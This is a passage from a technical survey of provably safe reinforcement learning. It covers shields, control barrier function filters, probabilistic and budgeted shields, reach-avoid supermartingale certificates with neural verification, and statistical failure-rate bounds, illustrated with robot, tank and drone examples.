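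The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region. For the tank, it stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also stops an open valve from closing when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could drain 3 litres. In both cases it acts several seconds before any rule would be broken.

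Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules always hold if the model covers the tank's real behaviour. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and the observations so far, that action would have a nonzero chance of leading to a violation, whatever the learner did afterwards.

A shield that blocks every action with a nonzero chance of an unsafe outcome is strict. In the corridor, it would never let the delivery robot drive past the stairwell, because driving carries a 1% risk of a fall. The robot would always creep and earn 6 points.

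### What the guarantee covers

A shield's guarantee applies to the policy and the shield together. It holds from the first training episode and for any learning algorithm, because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions. A cost limit is weaker because it constrains only an average, and most algorithms meet it only after training. A certificate for one fixed policy, such as a barrier certificate, no longer applies once further training changes the policy.

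The shield has to stay in place after training, because the policy has no safety guarantee without it. When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the learner can either penalize that action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If it credits the action, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals, because the shield makes them harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that some unsafe proposals may survive in the final policy even if they are penalized.

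### Filters for continuous motion

The tank's shield relies on a finite number of states. For a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h(s) that is zero or positive on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the state changes at the rate

ṡ = m(s) + b(s)a,

where m(s) is the motion without any action and b(s)a is the effect of action a. The filter accepts an action only if

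∇h(s)·(m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as the system nears the edge of the safe set, and may not fall at all on the edge. If the policy proposes an action u that fails this test, the filter makes the smallest correction that passes:

minimise ‖a − u‖² over all actions a that meet the condition.

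Because the condition is linear in a, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and sets its speed directly. If h is the distance to the wall and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition limits its speed to 0.5h. At 4 metres, the filter reduces a proposed 3 metres per second to 2 but leaves a proposed 1.5 unchanged. At 1 metre, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

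A heavy robot that controls only its acceleration needs a different function. At 4 metres per second and 10 centimetres from the wall, it will crash whatever it does, although its distance is still positive. The function h should therefore be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop from that speed, so h reaches zero 4 metres from the wall.

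Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that finding a suitable h is usually the hard part, especially with moving obstacles. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A predictive filter doesn't need a single formula. At every step, it searches for a sequence of actions that starts near the proposed one and ends in a known safe set, such as standing still. If it finds none, it continues with the previous plan.

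### When every step allows a fresh risk

Some risks can't be ruled out, such as a drone colliding with another aircraft that behaves erratically. For such cases, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most ε, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

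That assumption can let the total risk far exceed the limit ε. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at each one the robot can either wait safely or take a shortcut with a 1% chance of a crash. The designer sets ε to 1%. At the first step, the shield allows the shortcut because the robot could wait for the rest of the episode and keep its total risk at 1%. At the second step, the shield recalculates from the robot's present state, without counting the first risk, and allows the shortcut again. A robot that takes every shortcut crashes in 63% of episodes. In a smaller example by Könighofer and colleagues, a limit of 10% over four steps allows a risk of 34%.

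A threshold of 0.01% per step would keep the total within 1%, but only by blocking every shortcut, even a single one the designer would have accepted.

Probabilistic shields can still be useful. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. They set the risk threshold ε to 0, 3% or 5% over 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With ε = 0, the drone had to take a long detour around the buildings. With 3% or 5%, it learned faster and earned more reward than with ε = 0 or no shield.

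### A risk budget carried in the state

The 63% arises because the shield keeps no record of the risk already taken. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds such a record to the state as a budget x for the expected cost the agent may still incur. For each action, the policy chooses a probability and a share of the budget. Its shield, ProSh, raises each share to at least Q_b(s, a), an estimate of the lowest expected cost still achievable after taking action a in state s. If the average share then exceeds x, ProSh mixes in a backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, until the average equals x.

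In the corridor, the budget was 0.004 expected falls per delivery. Suppose the learner proposes to drive past the stairwell, and the estimates are exact. Driving adds 0.01 expected falls and creeping adds none, so ProSh lets the robot drive with probability 0.4 and makes it creep with probability 0.6. If the robot creeps and stays put, its remaining budget is 0, and it has to keep creeping. Overall, the robot falls in 0.4% of deliveries and earns 6.364 on average, the same as the best policy the linear program found. In the 100-step example, a budget of 1% would allow one shortcut, or a 1% chance of taking the shortcut at each step.

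ProSh has no model of the environment, so it learns Q_b with a neural network, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that network. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2γΔ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the starting budget and Δ is the largest error of Q_b for any state and action. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the permitted overrun is 1.98. That may be tolerable for a cost limit of 10, but it is useless for a 1% limit on the probability of a fall. To keep the overrun below 0.1 percentage points, the error would have to be at most about 0.000005 everywhere. A designer can't measure Δ without knowing the true minimum costs, and it is likely to be largest early in training. Like a CMDP budget, the bound also limits only the average.

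In tests on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each, ProSh stayed within its limit throughout on two tasks and after a few steps on two others. On the remaining two, where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, it sometimes exceeded the limit slightly. A version of Sauté RL stayed within the limit on those two tasks but earned almost no reward. The proof that ProSh's restrictions don't exclude the best policy covers only deterministic environments, although they didn't exclude it in the corridor.

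### Replacing, projecting or masking

Designers also have to choose how to block unsafe actions. Replacement substitutes a safe action, either picked at random or supplied by a fail-safe controller. Projection substitutes the nearest safe action, as a control barrier function filter does. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All the filters used the same safe set. From any state in this set, there is always an action that keeps the system inside it, whatever the disturbance. They trained five algorithms ten times each. The table gives the quadrotor results for TD3, which also learns from data collected by earlier policies, and PPO, which learns only from data collected by its latest policy. Rewards closer to zero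 are better.

| Filter | TD3: reward | TD3: actions changed | PPO: reward | PPO: actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | – | −0.86 | – |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.19 | 12% | −0.39 | 23% |
| Replacement, fail-safe controller | −0.26 | 5% | −0.27 | 27% |
| Projection | −0.25 | 26% | −0.31 | 47% |
| Masking | −0.16 | – | −0.43 | – |

The filtered policies had no violations, while both unfiltered ones were almost always unsafe. This confirms that the filters work as the theory predicts, but it doesn't test their model, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same range the safe set allowed for.

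Replacement scored highest on average across the five algorithms. With SAC, another algorithm that reuses old data, random replacement scored −0.15 and changed 5% of actions, while projection scored −0.20 and changed 52%. Projection puts the system on the edge of what is safe, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors at that edge can also leave the optimisation without a solution. For continuous actions, the study used a simple masking method that requires the safe actions to form a box in the middle of the full range. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

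The ranking depends on the learner, as the table shows, and both tasks are small. A version of PPO with a fixed set of actions learned to fly safely without a filter. Its reward of −0.11 was better than the same learner's reward with projection (−0.34) or masking (−0.25).

### Whether filters hurt learning

A filter can mislead a learner when it replaces the proposed action, because the reward then comes from the replacement. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action that the system carried out, but this doesn't suit every algorithm. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor test with random replacement, it made little difference to SAC, but it raised the share of changed actions from 23% to 86% for the PPO learner in the table, and from 2% to 82% for the PPO learner with a fixed set of actions. PPO assumes that its data come from its own policy, but the substituted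 actions come from the filter.

Projection also causes a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. If the filter limits a robot to 2 metres per second, proposals of 3, 5 and 9 all produce the same speed and the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 3 is closer to an acceptable speed than 9.

The severity of aliasing depends on where the designer puts the filter. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the learner trains a second network to predict the value of each proposal, and this network only approximates the flat region. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the learner differentiates through it. The executed speed is min(u, 2), whose slope is zero for any proposal u above 2, so the learning signal disappears. With several action variables, only the part of the signal that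 points straight at the safety boundary is lost. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm when the filter is part of the policy, although the best achievable value is the same in both cases under mild assumptions.

A common remedy is a penalty proportional to |u − 2|, so a proposal of 9 is penalized more than one of 3. With suitable remedies, filters inside the policy matched or outperformed filters in the environment on a range of tasks. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty for each intervention helped. For PPO with a fixed set of actions, projection changed 46% of actions without the penalty and 2% with it, and the reward improved from −0.34 to −0.24.

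*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that a perfect filter does not lower the best return a learner can eventually reach without failing. Such a filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which safety can be kept. It leaves any policy that never fails unchanged, so the learner can still use that policy and earn the same reward. The filter turns every other policy into one that never fails, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any policy that never fails.

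The theorem assumes that:

- the filter is perfect and never changes;
- every training episode starts in the safe set;
- the environment's probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- the same filter stays in place after training.

The equality fails if an overly cautious filter blocks the best safe route. The theorem also compares the filtered learner only with policies that never fail. In the corridor, the robot can score at most 6 points with a perfect filter, but 6.364 if the designer accepts a 0.4% risk. The theorem concerns the end of training, so it is compatible with the evidence that aliasing can slow a learner down or stop it from ever finding the best policy.

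The same paper tested approximate filters on a simulated car with more than 40 measurements, too many to compute a perfect filter. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by an attempt to stop, and accepted the action only if the car could come to rest safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with CPO or unfiltered SAC. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered learner. On the task of circling inside a walled area, the car learned much faster with the first filter and ended with a higher reward, probably because the filter prevented unproductive collisions. This filter has to simulate ahead at every step, so a real car would need a model to use it.

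Könighofer and colleagues saw a similar benefit when training a drone to avoid another that was trying to hit it. The shielded learner never crashed and needed only a fraction of the training time of the unshielded one, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many collisions.

### What a shield can't do

Könighofer and colleagues describe several limits. A shield can't be built if no safe action exists, in which case the designer has to relax the requirement. The size of the model is also a limit, because current methods can handle billions of states, but ten features with ten possible values each already produce 10 billion. Designers can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, but a realistic model may still be too large.

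A standard shield also requires the exact state. When sensors show only part of it, computing a policy can be very hard or undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case. The designer can still build a cautious shield that permits only some of the safe actions. Shields for several agents that act independently pose similar difficulties.

A shield cannot guarantee some goals because no finite sequence of events violates them. For example, a drone that hovers forever obeys a rule against collisions but never delivers its package. A shield can keep the drone out of situations where delivery has become impossible, such as having a drained battery too far from the destination, but whether the drone then arrives depends on the learner.

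The guarantee also covers only what is in the model. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but it can't ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle. Errors in the model can also make the shield allow unsafe actions. If the water tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second instead of the 2 assumed in the model, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow three seconds later.

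## Proving a safety bound from a model of the environment

A shield has to check every action while the system runs. With a model-based certificate, the designer instead does the work before deployment, using a model of the environment to prove that a frozen policy's violation probability is at most some number ε. If the model is accurate, the policy can then run without a shield, although the designer may still want to monitor the certificate during operation. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies this kind of monitoring.

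For a small model, the designer can calculate the failure probability by working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. One step earlier, the probability in each safe state is the average of the failure probabilities in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. The designer repeats this step back to the start. The calculation is exact, but *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) points out that it is generally intractable for systems with many state variables. If position and speed vary continuously, there are also infinitely many states. A certificate avoids calculating the failure probability state by state by using a single function to bound it in all of them.

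### Barrier certificates

Suppose a robot drives along a hall with a wall 3 metres to either side of the centre line. At each step, its policy halves its distance from the centre line, and then a gust of wind pushes it sideways by up to 1 metre. It starts within 2 metres of the centre line. If its distance from the line is at most 2 metres now, it is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 metres after the next step. So the robot never gets more than 2 metres from the centre line, however long it drives, and never hits a wall.

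B is a barrier certificate, which means that it is low wherever an episode can start, it is high in every unsafe state, and no step takes it from low to high. It shows that the policy doesn't need correcting, whereas the control barrier functions in the previous section correct the policy's actions.

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. The argument for the hall fails if the gusts have no maximum size, as with a normal distribution, because then any step could carry the robot into a wall. In 2007, Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas published a version for random disturbances. Their function only has to behave well on average, and it gives a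 bound on the probability of failure.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

A robot usually has to get somewhere as well as stay safe. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for both requirements, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that, with probability at least p, the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state. The certificate is a continuous function V that gives each state a number, roughly a danger level, and meets four conditions:

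1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every state where an episode can start.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the average of V over the possible next states is at most V(x) − ρ, where ρ is a fixed positive number.

For p = 99%, the danger level has to climb from at most 1 to at least 100 before the system can fail. Such a climb is rare because the level falls on average at every step. The certificate is named after the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. The fourth condition doesn't apply where V is above 1/(1 − p), because any episode that gets that high already counts as a failure in the proof.

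The proof relies on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. For any supermartingale X₀, X₁, X₂, … that is never negative, and any λ > 0,

P(Xₜ ≥ λ at some step t) ≤ E[X₀]/λ.

Markov's inequality, used earlier to bound the chance of a high total cost, would bound the chance that X is above λ at one particular step. Adding up that bound over 1,000 steps would make it 1,000 times as large. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that X is above λ at any step, without that increase.

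To prove it, we freeze the process at its value when it first reaches λ or more. The expected value of the frozen process still never increases, so after n steps it is at most E[X₀]. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the frozen process is at λ or above after n steps is therefore at most E[X₀]/λ. This happens exactly when the original process has reached λ or more at some point in those n steps, so the chance of that has the same bound. The bound holds for every n, and so for the whole infinite run.

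For the certificate, X is the value of V along an episode. It starts at no more than 1, and λ is 1/(1 − p), so the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 − p. An episode can't stay forever between the target and the danger level, because V would keep falling by at least ρ per step on average and end up below zero. So with probability 1 an episode reaches either the target or the danger level, and the chance that it reaches the target first is at least p.

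### A robot near a cliff

Suppose a robot stands five steps from a cliff. At every step, it moves one step towards the cliff with probability 0.3 and one step away with probability 0.7, and it has unlimited room behind it. Let x be its net number of steps towards the cliff, so that it starts at x = 0 and falls at x = 5. Take V(x) = (7/3)^x. After one more step, the average of V is

0.3 × (7/3)^(x+1) + 0.7 × (7/3)^(x−1) = (0.7 + 0.3) × (7/3)^x = V(x).

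The expected value of V is therefore constant. V is 1 at the start and (7/3)⁵, or about 69.2, at the cliff. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the robot ever falls is at most (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%. This bound depends on the 0.3 being accurate.

In this case, the bound equals the exact probability of a fall. The robot either falls or drifts ever further from the cliff, where V approaches 0. Since the average of V stays at 1, the probability of a fall times 69.2 must equal 1.

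Other functions give weaker bounds or none. V(x) = 2^x falls by 5% per step on average and is 32 at the cliff, which proves that the risk is at most 3.1%. V(x) = 2.5^x would give 1.0%, which is below the true risk, but it rises by 3% per step on average, so it doesn't qualify. Chen and colleagues explain certificates as upper bounds on the exact failure probability that the backwards calculation would give. Here that probability is (7/3)^(x−5), and the bound from 2^x, which is 2^(x−5), is higher everywhere short of the cliff.

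### Why safety alone needs no strict decrease

The function (7/3)^x doesn't meet the fourth condition, which requires V to fall by at least ρ on average. This doesn't matter for a pure safety requirement, because Ville's inequality only requires that V never rise in expectation. Žikelić and colleagues note that with an empty target and ρ = 0, their certificate becomes the older stochastic barrier function.

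The strict decrease rules out policies that are safe because they do nothing, like the drone in the previous section that hovers forever. If the robot never moves, V stays constant, so the fourth condition fails.

Suppose a charging station is five steps behind the robot's starting point, at x = −5. The function V(x) = 1 + x/5 is 0 at the charger, 1 at the start and 2 at the cliff, and it falls by 0.08 per step on average. Since it starts at 1 and can't go below 0, the robot reaches either the charger or the cliff within 1/0.08 = 12.5 steps on average. But V gives a weak safety bound. Because it is only 2 at the cliff, it guarantees only a 50% chance of reaching the charger first. The function 2^x falls by at least 0.003 per step on average between the charger and the cliff, and it gives a lower bound of 96.9%, close to the true probability of 98.6%.

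Some systems are certain to fail eventually. Cao and colleagues give the example of a bounded safe region with normally distributed disturbances, where a large enough disturbance will occur sooner or later. No certificate can prove that such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever, but a modified certificate can still bound the risk over T steps. If the certificate, a function V of the state, is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises in expectation by at most b per step, the probability of failure within T steps is at most V(x₀) + bT, where x₀ is the starting state.

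In the windy hall, suppose the gusts have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The function V(x) = x²/9 is 1 at the walls. After one step, its average is V(x)/4 + 0.0011, so b is 0.0011. For a robot that starts on the centre line, the risk is therefore at most 1.1% over 10 steps and 11% over 100. Both bounds are correct but far too high, because the robot's distance from the centre line settles at a standard deviation of about 12 centimetres, which puts the walls some 26 standard deviations away. A steeper function would give a much smaller bound.

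### Training a network to be the certificate

A designer can guess the right function for a robot on a line, but seldom for a robot with a neural network as its policy. Earlier methods searched among polynomials by convex optimisation, which restricted them to polynomial environments and policies. Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a second neural network and find it with a loop of two programs, a learner and a verifier:

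1. The learner starts from a policy trained with PPO, which receives a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states.
2. It trains a candidate V on a finite set of states, penalizing it wherever it breaks one of the conditions. The network's output layer makes negative values impossible.
3. The verifier checks the remaining conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, the candidate is a valid certificate and the loop ends.
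4. Otherwise, the verifier adds the states where the candidate failed to the learner's training set and makes its own grid finer. The learner then adjusts both V and the policy, and the verifier checks again.

Only the verifier has to be rigorous. The learner can use rough averages and random samples, because a bad candidate will fail the check.

The hard part of the check is the fourth condition, which must hold at infinitely many states. The verifier covers the state space with a grid so fine that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. It then relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If V has a Lipschitz constant L_V of 10, its value changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. Let L_f and L_π be the constants of the environment model and the policy. Between a grid point and any state near it, V itself differs by at most L_V τ. The average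 next value of V differs by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ, since the present state affects the next one both directly and through the action the policy chooses. So if V falls on average by more than

τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1),

at a grid point, it also falls at every state nearby. With L_V = 10 and both other constants equal to 1, K is 30. A grid with τ = 0.01 then requires V to fall by more than 0.3 at each grid point. A finer grid would reduce this margin but would need more points.

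The verifier uses interval arithmetic for the start and unsafe states. It feeds a whole grid cell into the network as a range of inputs and computes a range that must contain all the outputs. It bounds the average over the random disturbances similarly, by dividing their range into intervals and assuming the worst value in each.

To get this result, the designer must give the verifier the environment model, its Lipschitz constant and the exact distribution of the disturbances. The state space must also be bounded, and the system must be unable to leave it. Cao and colleagues note that many systems have no such closed region. Without one, V is undefined at some of the possible next states, so its average over them is undefined too. They suggest treating everything outside the region as unsafe, which restores the proof.

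### The first results

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop in 2022 on three simulated tasks, each with a three-hour limit. They trained the starting policies with PPO for 100 iterations in the first experiment and only 20 in the second. In the second experiment, they then ran the loop both with the policy fixed and with the policy free to change. The table gives the highest probability of reaching the target safely that the verifier could confirm.

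| Task | Well-trained policy, adjusted in the loop | Undertrained policy, fixed | Undertrained policy, adjusted in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | Failed | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | Failed | 80.9% |

The method was the first to prove such guarantees over unlimited time for general nonlinear systems with random disturbances. A robot with a 93.3% guarantee might still fail once in 15 episodes. The method also succeeded only when its loop could change the policy. Every attempt to certify a fixed policy failed (middle column), which is the case that applies to a designer who has already chosen one.

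### Logarithmic certificates

The 2022 method is hard to use when p is close to 1. To prove a probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 at the start to 1,000,000 in the unsafe states. If the start is one unit away from the unsafe states, L_V must be at least 999,999, and the grid has to be extremely fine to compensate.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. It then only has to climb from 0 to ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. In the cliff example, the steep curve (7/3)^x becomes the straight line 0.85x. If W is the new function, the fourth condition becomes

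ln E[exp(W(next state))] ≤ W(x) − ρ,

and exp(W) is an ordinary certificate, so the proof by Ville's inequality still applies.

The logarithm also lets the verifier use a coarser grid. In the original method, the verifier subtracts the same amount τK at every grid point, and K depends on the steepest part of V. With the logarithm, a move of distance τ changes exp(W) by at most a certain percentage, so the required margin is small wherever the danger level is low. In one of Badings and colleagues' numerical examples, with p = 99.99%, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so a two-dimensional grid needs over 3,600 times fewer points.

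Computing a neural network's smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound. Badings and colleagues found a quick way to tighten this bound. For a small network that they work through by hand, it drops from 10 to 4. Their verifier also refines the grid only around points where the check fails and a finer grid might help.

On four two-dimensional tasks, including the three from 2022, the new method certified a success probability of at least 99.9999%, or at most one failure in a million episodes, in an average of 42 to 175 seconds. Confirming that rate through test runs would take millions of trials. Badings and colleagues also ran their own version of the 2022 method on the same computer, with a limit of 30 minutes. That version certified 99.9% on the linear system but only 80% on the pendulum and collision avoidance, and it failed at every level on a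 harder version of the linear system.

On one of two tasks with three state variables, the method certified a bound of 99.9999% in about 8 minutes. On the other, a robot moving in a plane, it certified 99.99% in about 7 minutes but failed to certify 99.9999%. With four state variables, it certified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. As in the 2022 work, the loop could adjust the policy along the way.

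### Why cost grows with dimension

The four-dimensional result was harder to get mainly because it needs a much larger grid. If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.01, the grid needs 40,000 points for two variables, 27 million for three, and about 26 billion for four. Each added variable also requires narrower cells, because the distance in this check is the sum of the differences in all variables. Local refinement saves many of these points, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

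Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, measured the growth on one family of systems, geometric Brownian motion, in which the size of the random disturbances depends on the state. These systems run in continuous time, so the certificate has to bound V's expected rate of change, which depends on V's slope and curvature. Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell, and train the network to reduce the total. Once the total is zero, the certificate is valid everywhere, so they don't use a separate verifier. The table shows what it took to certify a 95% probability of reaching the target safely.

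| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Among recent complete proofs for general systems with random disturbances, the largest appears to cover five variables. In the same comparison, a method that Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina published in 2025 ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller and a certificate together for NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. This took 23 hours with three state variables describing the aircraft's forward and vertical motion. The certificate proves a 95% chance of a safe transition to forward flight, while every simulated flight succeeded.

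These are small systems by the standards of reinforcement learning. The race car model from the section on safe exploration needed 45 numbers, and splitting each into just two ranges would produce 35 trillion cells.

Other kinds of verifier have the same difficulty. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for a counterexample by logical reasoning instead of using a grid. In a test on linear systems in *SCORE* (2026), methods that combine neural networks with these solvers failed beyond two dimensions because the solvers timed out. A statistical method in the same paper handled 500 dimensions.

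Kong and colleagues also tried sampling. They drew up to a million random states and solved a linear program for the network's last layer so that the certificate's conditions held at all of them. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the dimension of the state space, and a ten-dimensional system took about 94 seconds. But the guarantee is weaker. With 99.9999999% confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region that makes up at most 0.013% of the sampling distribution. If V can rise in that region, Ville's inequality no longer gives a bound, and even a tiny region can lie on the system's route in every episode. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on failure follows only if the conditions also hold in the leftover region.

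### When structure replaces the grid

Much larger systems can be proved safe if they have a helpful structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a network of coupled oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 13 minutes, and a motorway model with 1,000 in 9 minutes.

Their method applies to monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. On the motorway, more cars now never means fewer cars later. The method also requires that raising a state variable never makes an unsafe state safe. Under these conditions, the state with the highest values in a cell is the worst one. If the system stays safe from there, it stays safe from every other state in the cell, so the verifier can check that one state instead of a grid of points across the cell. Verifying the oscillator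 network took 13,666 simulator queries, while a competing method based on Lipschitz constants would have needed at least 2^13,659.

Alavi and colleagues prove that for such systems, a monotone barrier certificate exists whenever the system is safe, so restricting the search to monotone functions doesn't rule out certifying any safe system. Their method doesn't need the environment's equations, only a simulator and the knowledge that the environment is monotone. If the environment isn't monotone, the corner may not be the worst state and the proof fails. Unlike a supermartingale, the certificate covers every disturbance in a fixed range, as in the first version of the windy hall, and doesn't give a failure probability. A system with a small unavoidable chance of failure can't get such a certificate.

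Other recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to find a function. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), like Kong and colleagues' work, builds the check into training, so the certificate is valid once the training loss reaches zero. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), shows that reinforcement learning can itself produce a suitable function. Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 for each step in the target and 0 elsewhere, with discount factor γ. Let U(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s. Outside the target, U(s) is γ times the average of U over the next states, so that average, U(s)/γ, is higher than U(s). U therefore rises on average as the system approaches the target, and subtracting it from its highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), gives a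 function that falls on average.

Abate and colleagues' theorems cover policies that meet their requirement with probability 1, including in continuous state spaces. Their experiments use small grid worlds, where they could compute U exactly. In a larger problem, a neural network would only approximate U, and a verifier would still have to check that approximation over the whole state space.

### What a failed search means

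A certificate that the verifier accepts proves the bound for that model, but a failed search doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe. The three undertrained policies in the 2022 experiment may have been unsafe, or they may have been safe but the loop couldn't prove it in three hours.

The cliff example shows one way this can happen. With the charger at x = −5, the best straight-line certificate proves only 50%, so a search limited to straight lines would fail to certify 90%, although the robot succeeds 98.6% of the time. Neural networks can represent far more functions, but a small one has the same problem. When Cao and colleagues searched for a reach-avoid supermartingale for a fixed two-dimensional system, a network with two hidden layers of four units could not certify 80%, while one with two layers of eight did so in 31 seconds. For another system, their neural search found no certificate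 of any type in ten rounds, while a search among polynomials proved 90% in about 6 seconds.

Certification also depends on the training settings. Badings and colleagues couldn't reliably certify all of their pendulum policies at 99.9999% with one set of training parameters, but they could with another. The verifier can also reject a valid function if the grid is too coarse, because it requires a margin of τK that the function may not have.

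More computing time may not solve the problem. Cao and colleagues note that the learner-verifier loop may never terminate, and that counterexamples don't always improve the next candidate. The certificate conditions are also incomplete in general, so a system can meet its requirement even though no function satisfies them. For some newer conditions, a suitable function does exist under extra assumptions, such as a single starting state and a true success probability strictly above p, but the search still has to find it.

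A designer needs separate evidence to show that a policy is unsafe. The simplest kind is recorded failures in simulation. Cao and colleagues also describe a way to prove an upper limit on the probability of success. They reverse the inequalities in one of the newer conditions, and any function that satisfies the reversed inequalities gives such a limit. If a designer finds a function that gives a limit of 85%, no search can certify the policy at 90%.

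## Bounding the failure rate of a fixed policy from data

A designer who has no model of the environment, or whose search for a certificate failed, can still get a statistical certificate by freezing the policy, running it many times and counting the failures. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the method works as well for the race car, which has 45, as for a robot on a line.

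### Counting clean runs

Suppose a policy breaks the safety requirement with probability ε in each episode, independently. The chance of N episodes without a violation is (1 − ε)^N, and it is lower still if the true violation probability is higher than ε. So a designer who sees N clean runs and concludes that the violation probability is at most ε has a chance of at most

β = (1 − ε)^N

of reaching that conclusion when it is false. Solving for ε gives

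ε = 1 − β^(1/N), or roughly ln(1/β)/N.

With 10,000 clean runs and β = 10⁻⁷, ε is about 0.0016. The designer can be almost certain of this bound, but it still allows an average of about 16 failures per 10,000 episodes. The table shows how many clean runs other bounds require.

| Bound on violation probability (ε) | β = 5% | β = 0.1% | β = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 1,604 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,900 | about 16,100 |
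| One in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million | about 16.1 million |

Raising confidence by lowering β from 5% to 10⁻⁷ takes only about five times as many runs, whereas dividing ε by ten takes ten times as many. At one minute per run, 16 million runs on one robot would take 30 years.

If the certificate is false, which is the risk that β measures, it puts no limit on how often the policy fails.

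The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that they start and unfold as they would in deployment, and that the designer fixes their number in advance. A designer who restarts the count after every failure can eventually certify almost any policy. For example, a policy that fails 1% of the time takes about 1,940 runs on average to produce 300 clean ones in a row.

### When some runs fail

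A few failures weaken the bound but don't rule one out. If k of the N runs fail, ε is the solution of

β = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The right side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the violation probability is ε. With k = 0, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, call this the holdout method, because it uses test runs that played no part in the design.

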